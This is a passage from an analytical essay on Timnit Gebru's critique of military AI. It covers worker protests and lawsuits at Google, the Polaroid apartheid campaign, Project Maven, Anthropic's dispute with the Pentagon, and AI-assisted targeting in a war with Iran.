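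The workers have done better in court so far, on different grounds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from punishing people who oppose discrimination. In September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman allowed a group of the fired workers to pursue a Title VII retaliation claim, though she dismissed some claims under state and local law. Google had argued that the protest was unreasonable, given the company's interest in a "harmonious and efficient operation", and that the law therefore did not protect it. Freeman replied that whether the protest was unreasonable depended on facts the court did not yet have.

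In July 2026 a New York judge, Jesse Furman, let part of a second suit go forward. The plaintiff, Skaf, had worked at Google for 15 years and helped plan the sit-in. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) quotes Furman's summary of her allegations. She says Google's moderators left up an internal message reading "Israel will prevail", then removed her own post, "Palestine will prevail", and temporarily banned her from the platform. The first message apparently stayed up because it was posted before a company instruction of 12 October 2023 to avoid discussing the war. A court may accept that explanation or find that Google applied its rules unequally.

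Both suits concern how Google treated its employees. If the workers win, they will have shown that the company punished people for complaining about discrimination, but they will not gain a right to refuse military work. John Logan, a labour scholar at San Francisco State University, told Bloomberg that tech workers could argue for such a right because a say over how their product is used is a "key issue" in their kind of job. Neither judge has accepted that argument, and the Microsoft memo supports the opposite view.

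### Gebru on organised labour

Gebru appears to have made no published statement on the April 2024 firings. Four months earlier, in her essay *Stopping Harmful AI Systems* (Gebru, 2023), she had explained why she supports such protests. She wrote the essay for The Economist's annual *The World Ahead*, and a Polish newspaper reprinted it.

She argues there that AI depends on a great deal of human work, much of it hidden and badly paid, and that the people who do it can therefore limit what companies build. She points to Kenyan content moderators who worked for contractors of Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance and formed a union in 2023. She also draws on the argument of Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver, that the less labour companies can exploit, the fewer harmful systems they can build at a profit. Gebru sees better-paid workers as allies. She praises the Google employees who protested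 against AI for drone warfare, and names No Tech for Apartheid as another case of workers objecting to the use of their labour in harmful technology.

Williams's argument about cost works best for data labelling and moderation, which need many people and become much more expensive if wages rise. It works less well for Nimbus, because Google can afford to pay its engineers and can replace 50 of them. Engineers have other leverage. They may know what the company is selling before the public does, they can embarrass it, and some of them are hard to replace.

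### The Polaroid precedent

In late 2023 DAIR and the publisher Haymarket Books held two online panels in support of No Tech for Apartheid. Gebru moderated the first, and DAIR's *#NoTechForApartheid* summarises what her guests said. Matt Mahmoudi, who researches AI for Amnesty International, argued that technology exists only through tech workers' labour, which they can withhold. Mona Shtaya, a Palestinian digital rights campaigner, encouraged workers to speak up, sign petitions and leak information.

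Haymarket Books' *#NoTechForApartheid* lists Alex Hanna of DAIR as moderator of the second panel. The panel's speakers included Ariel Koren, who said Google had pushed her out in 2022 for organising against Nimbus, and Caroline Hunter, whose campaign at Polaroid was the precedent the organisers wanted tech workers to know about.

Hunter was a young chemist at Polaroid in 1970 when she and a colleague, Ken Williams, discovered that South Africa was using the company's instant-photo identification system. The apartheid government made Black people carry photo passbooks that controlled where they could live and work. The two founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. They demanded that the company leave South Africa, denounce apartheid there and in the United States, and give its South African profits to liberation movements. When it refused, they called for a public boycott.

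Polaroid fired Hunter in 1971. That year it also banned sales to the South African government but kept selling to other customers through a local distributor. In November 1977 the Boston Globe reported that the distributor had been secretly supplying the government, and Polaroid then ended its business in the country, seven years after the protest began.

DAIR's summary fairly says that "eventually, the boycott campaign worked", but it doesn't explain how. The workers' protest and the boycott led Polaroid to adopt a rule, and the sales ended only when a newspaper showed that someone was breaking it. Polaroid was also free to leave whenever it chose, while the terms Google accepted for Nimbus prevent it from doing the same, as Koren pointed out on the panel.

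### Protests at Google and Microsoft since 2018

The protest that Gebru praised in her essay is also the clearest success. In 2018 Google employees learned, partly from news reports, that their company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone and other imagery. Thousands objected and some resigned. Their open letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" (quoted in *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, In These Times). They asked Google to end the Maven contract and publish a policy against building warfare technology.

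Google agreed not to renew the contract and published its AI Principles, which promised not to build AI "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". This was less than the letter had asked for, since Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. But the principles gave employees a standard to hold the company to. When Google won Nimbus in 2021, Skaf asked whether the contract complied with them.

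In February 2025 Google dropped the promise, along with a similar one about surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on the technology, including for national security. In April 2026 Google announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work.

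Several people left Google over its Pentagon contract. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director resigned in June 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, stopped work the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity through power grids and was already troubled by Nimbus. She objected to what Google was already doing, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who have quit because they fear AI might one day turn against humanity. In her letter to colleagues, she called the race to deploy AI agents "in this society and historical moment" a terrible idea. Neither departure is known to have changed the agreement.

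In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, a partial success for the company's critics. Nasr's group had been campaigning for more than a year, and in August some of its members had occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. But Smith said that the Guardian's report had prompted the review behind the decision, and that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The protests probably made the report harder to ignore, but Microsoft did not meet the workers' main demand, since it continued its other business with the Israeli military.

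These cases are few and differ in many ways, but two conditions seem to matter. The first is that the company can leave the contract cheaply. The Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at the start, and Google only had to let it lapse. Nimbus is worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together and comes with penalties for restricting the service. The second is public evidence that a customer is doing something the company has said it does not allow. Polaroid and Microsoft both acted after newspapers published such evidence. It is harder for Google's critics to find, because Google has withdrawn its promise about weapons and the Pentagon work is classified.

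The number of protesters also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. Thousands of people objected to Maven, while a little over 100 took part in the protests of April 2024. The firings may have discouraged others. One of the fired workers told Bloomberg that support for the campaign had grown since the sit-in, but that growth has not changed the contract so far.

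### Should employees decide?

Many people who accept that staff protest can work think that it should not. They argue that elected governments are accountable to voters for defence, and that if enough Google engineers refuse a contract, people who answer to nobody outside the company may deprive a government of tools it considers necessary. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued in 2019 that such disputes belong to the political and judicial system, not Silicon Valley. He has a commercial interest in that view, since Palantir now supplies Maven's main system. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has defended Nimbus in similar terms, saying in November 2023 that he was proud to work with "like-minded governments that share democratic values".

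Protesters also do not necessarily speak for the whole workforce. After the sit-ins, both pro-Palestinian and pro-Israeli posts filled Google's internal forums, and other employees said the subject did not belong at work. If staff protest may end a contract that Gebru opposes, it may also end one she would support.

Maven weakens both sides of this argument. After Google left, the Pentagon found other suppliers and expanded the programme. The employees had therefore kept Google out of the work but left the decision about defence with the government. Because the government could go elsewhere, however, the protest also did little for the people the drones were pointed at. To do more, workers would have to organise across the industry, as Gebru wants, but the democratic objection would become more serious with each company they persuaded.

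The objection is weaker for Nimbus than for the Pentagon. American voters can remove the government that runs the Pentagon but not Israel's, and neither can Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who are most exposed to the Israeli military's use of AI. The US government could block such exports, so there is some democratic control over the sale, but voters cannot judge the sale well when its terms are secret.

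Even when the customer is the Pentagon, the argument applies only to staff who try to stop their company from selling to it. It is not a reason to make any particular engineer do the work, and anyone who can afford to resign can do so, as Liguori did.

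## Military money and the pursuit of general-purpose AI

Beyond her arguments about specific products such as facial recognition and Nimbus, Gebru argues that the AI industry builds what its funders want, and that those funders are mainly corporations and militaries. The leading companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do any intellectual task rather than one defined task. In her view, nobody can test such a system for safety as they would a bridge or a drug, because nobody has specified what it is for. She also argues that the people it harms have no say in whether it is built.

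Gebru has made these points at different times, and only some of them about war.

### Who pays for AI

In her June 2026 interview with Scientific American, Gebru called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy". She said the first thing she would change about American science is where the money comes from, so that research serves curiosity and people's well-being. She offered as a model Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that makes tools for reviving languages and built its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon.

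Gebru's experience at Google is evidence that a funder can suppress research it dislikes. MIT Sloan quotes her as saying that once companies censor research, the papers that come out are "more like propaganda". This goes too far as a general rule, since she was working at Microsoft when she co-wrote *Gender Shades*, which found fault with a Microsoft product. Her reasoning also applies to DAIR's funders, which include charitable foundations. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that funders rarely dictate results but do choose which projects get large sums.

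The Pentagon has paid for AI research since the 1960s, but it did not start the race to build artificial general intelligence. Gebru traced that race to private money at a 2023 event with the philosopher Émile Torres, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* She said that Elon Musk and Peter Thiel had funded DeepMind, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, only in July 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, according to AI Now Institute's *How AI Safety Took a Backseat to Military Money*.

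Militaries therefore came to these companies as customers, after others had paid to found them, but customers can still change a product. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records that The Intercept sued to obtain, which show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company xAI. A companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The reason may be innocent, since models built for the public often refuse questions about weapons that an army has to ask. But companies also use refusals to enforce their limits on how models are used, so the Pentagon may have been asking to loosen those limits.

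### The TESCREAL paper

"The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), by Gebru and Torres, tries to explain why so many companies want AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of technological utopia, and that the movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, the belief that technology should radically enhance human beings.

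Longtermism has the most direct bearing on war. Longtermists hold that the value of what we do now depends mainly on its effects in the far future, because so many people could live then. At the Truthdig event, Torres cited an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> possible future people. On that estimate, a one-in-10<sup>40</sup> chance of saving the future is worth 10<sup>18</sup> lives on average, over a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Any war that leaves survivors looks small by comparison. Gebru objects that this reasoning suits billionaires because it gives them a reason to worry about AGI and not about the workers they exploit.

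Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, notes that they concede many people working on AGI do not hold these views. Gebru and Torres's historical argument also proves less than it might seem to. Gebru told the podcast Reimagining the Internet that eugenicists had founded statistics and that the field still contained essential tools. If statistics can outgrow its origins, AGI research could too, and critics have to judge it by what it does now.

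The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres write that "undefined systems like 'AGI'" cannot be appropriately tested for safety. By contrast, an engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it must carry, and a drug trial tests a particular dose against a particular disease. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a clear, limited purpose instead of AGI.

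One answer is to test each use of a general system separately, as engineers test a bridge rather than testing its steel for every purpose. An army could test a general model on one job, such as summarising intercepted messages, and forbid other uses. A limited purpose also doesn't guarantee safety. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool designed only to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but did much worse in hospitals. Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used to propose people as targets, also had a single job. The argument is strongest against a buyer who wants a general system without agreeing to limit its uses.

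Gebru doesn't seem to have applied this argument to weapons herself, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*, Khlaaf draws on her training in safety engineering for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, where a failure can kill people. When Democracy Now! interviewed both women on 13 August 2026, Khlaaf discussed military AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, while Gebru talked about bias and hype.

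Gebru's main examples of people who should have a say in AI are data workers, refugees at borders and people whom facial recognition misidentifies. She wants developers to work "context by context, community by community", according to Stanford HAI's *Ethical AI Requires Institutional and Structural Change*. Civilians in an enemy country are not among her main examples, though they have even less say over a weapon than refugees have over a border camera.

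### Existential risk and defence contracts

In a November 2026 podcast interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru connected the military to talk of existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills all people or permanently ruins humanity's future. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" because of their planned share offerings and "the defense contracts they want". In her view, the companies are telling people that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

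A month earlier, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru had said that AI executives were selling "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves, so that they could avoid liability under existing laws. Two days before that interview, leading AI executives had signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House.

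The link between fear of AI and military contracts is plausible, because a general who thinks AI will decide the next war will pay for it. But the fear predates the contracts. Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he replied that only AI could kill everyone. Torres, a former longtermist, remembers years of failing to interest powerful people in the subject. Many of these people probably mean what they say, even if their belief can also bring in business.

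Gebru's explanation is also hard to test. In the same podcast, she said the companies were now using talk of doom as an excuse not to sell shares. If such talk can help both a company that wants to sell shares and one that doesn't, either choice would fit her explanation.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Gebru is right that Anthropic wanted defence work. When it signed its Pentagon contract, the company called the deal "a new chapter" in its support for national security, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). But in early 2026 it still refused to let the military use its models to target weapons autonomously or to conduct surveillance in the United States, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

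The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use cases" (DefenseScoop, 2026), and said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. The best argument for the Pentagon is that the law already limits what it may do, and a supplier should not add its own rules. But such broad permission leaves testers without a defined use to test, the problem Gebru and Torres warned about.

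Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The formal notice followed on 4 March. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen calls the designation unprecedented against an American company. OpenAI soon announced its own Pentagon deal and said it had secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted and more.

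Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that when Anthropic went to court, more than 30 employees of its rivals Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting it. They included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's account of the "Stochastic Parrots" dispute in 2020.

Gebru seems not to have commented publicly on the dispute, so applying her argument to it is an inference. A company that cared only about defence contracts would have accepted the terms. Anthropic risked $200 million and its relationship with the government. It may have hoped to improve its reputation, but nobody could have been confident that this would make up for what it stood to lose.

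Gebru's argument is stronger on what Anthropic was willing to sell. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools hours after Hegseth's declaration. The company's restrictions did not rule this out as long as people made the targeting decisions. Its surveillance restriction covered only the United States, so it left out most of the people she worries about.

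### Maven in the Iran war

The bombing of Iran began on 28 February. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's system for Project Maven, to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Google had left Project Maven after its employees protested. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, or one every minute and a half. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once. Democracy Now! (2026) reports that by day 32 of the war, the administration was claiming 11,000 targets.

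On the first morning, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Other reports put the toll above 170. Klare cites a New York Times report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. As of June, the US government had not officially admitted harming civilians and said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base.

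There are several explanations for how this happened:

- **Old information.** Analyses of satellite images by NPR, CBC and CNN pointed to an American strike based on outdated information, according to AI Realist (2026).
- **An AI error.** Some commentators speculated that Claude, which Maven reportedly used, had mistaken the school for a military target. The journalist Karen Hao told Science Friday that this was unclear, and that US officials had called AI's involvement unlikely.
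- **Human failures around the software.** Newsweek cites press reports, based on US officials, that blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI as well as old intelligence.

These can all be partly true. Software can process an outdated record correctly and still direct a missile at a school, and an officer who trusts the software may not check the record's date. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

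The Pentagon's investigation would help to settle this, but the public has not seen it. On 10 March a White House spokesperson confirmed that a full report would come out. Months later the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel money until he released it, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). Newsweek found that it was still unpublished on 26 November. Gebru seems to have said nothing publicly about Minab or about Maven's use in Iran. Her complaint about secrecy in policing applies more strongly here, because the families of the dead cannot vote in American elections or easily sue in American courts.

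### People who fear extinction and oppose military AI

Gebru's account of existential risk best fits Musk, who warned of extinction for years and now runs a company with Pentagon ties, but it fits others badly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter in July 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In 2018 it organised a pledge not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. Jaan Tallinn, whom Gebru lists among the billionaires promoting fear of AI, co-founded the institute. Yoshua Bengio, whose turn to "full-blown Doomer mode" she regretted at the Truthdig event, had signed the letter against Amazon's sale of facial recognition to police.

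Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, is a more recent example. His earlier research on why AI systems might seek power is well known among people who worry about existential risk. In July 2026 he published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, about his attempt to stop Google's agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. It begins with Google's part in supplying immigration enforcement, after Homeland Security officers killed at least two people in January.

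Turner wrote a framework of limits and oversight for government AI contracts. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed it. He took his case to Jeff Dean and tried to mobilise leading researchers at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, nobody evaluated his framework, and Google then quietly signed.

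Biddle had contrasted Sofia Liguori, who resigned over the same agreement, with researchers who leave because they fear an AI apocalypse. Turner is a safety researcher who left over the military contract, so the two groups overlap. But his account also partly supports Gebru. He concludes that powerful people and institutions broke their promises about AI ethics under pressure, and he mockingly renames the conference's organisers the "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI". Concern about extinction evidently did not stop him from opposing a military contract, but it also did not lead his prominent colleagues to risk joining him.

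### If the systems work

By late 2026, "faulty, unreliable systems" was at best an incomplete description of AI models. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and models have become more capable since. A program that can do this is more than a parrot, and executives who call their systems powerful are not simply overselling them.

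A powerful system can still be unreliable. One speaker in the Science Friday discussion said that chatbots make things up when users ask for detail on a subject they know well, and that this problem remains in military settings. The remark was about language models in general and doesn't show how often Maven is wrong.

Unlike a mathematical proof, the claim that a building is not a school cannot be verified by a program, so people have to verify it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Common Dreams, says that humans need to check AI's output "when the stakes are life and death".

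If engineers fixed all these problems, the objections about misidentified targets and inadequate tests would mostly disappear, and some civilians would live because of it. Gebru's argument that accuracy does not make a use legitimate would remain. A flawless system would still strike whomever its commanders chose, under whatever rules they set for killing bystanders. It would also make mass surveillance cheaper, because a government would need fewer people to watch everyone else. Losing those people matters because they can refuse an unlawful order, and the customer wants software that rarely refuses.

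Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, asks who will be responsible for AI's mistakes in war, RTÉ reports. Better software would make those mistakes rarer, but people would still have to decide who is responsible for the ones that remain.

### What if rivals build it?

Supporters of military AI argue that democracies must not abstain. If China or Russia can find and strike targets much faster, an army without AI could lose, and the people it defends would have even less say over how the winner used the technology. Supporters add that engineers who refuse to help don't stop rival countries from using AI, and may leave their own side with worse tools. Military officials also promise cheaper operations that put fewer people in danger, and credit Maven with making it much quicker to find and strike targets. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute,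 warns that many such claims remain untested.

This is a strong argument for some military AI, particularly for defence against missiles and drones, but it doesn't justify every use. Domestic surveillance does little to deter a foreign army, and a system that picks the wrong targets doesn't help its user win a war. Anthropic accepted the case for arming democracies and still kept its two limits. Turner likewise argues that Google can work with democracies against China without giving in to every demand Trump makes. The Iran war is also a poor example of catching up with a rival, since Iran was not ahead of the United States in AI.

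Gebru argues that no technology is inevitable. She told Reimagining the Internet that people decide what to build and can say no. This is a good reply to a company that presents AGI as inevitable, but a weaker one to a government with a hostile neighbour, because one country's decision not to build a weapon doesn't bind the other. A treaty could bind both, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying, and software is much easier to hide than missiles.
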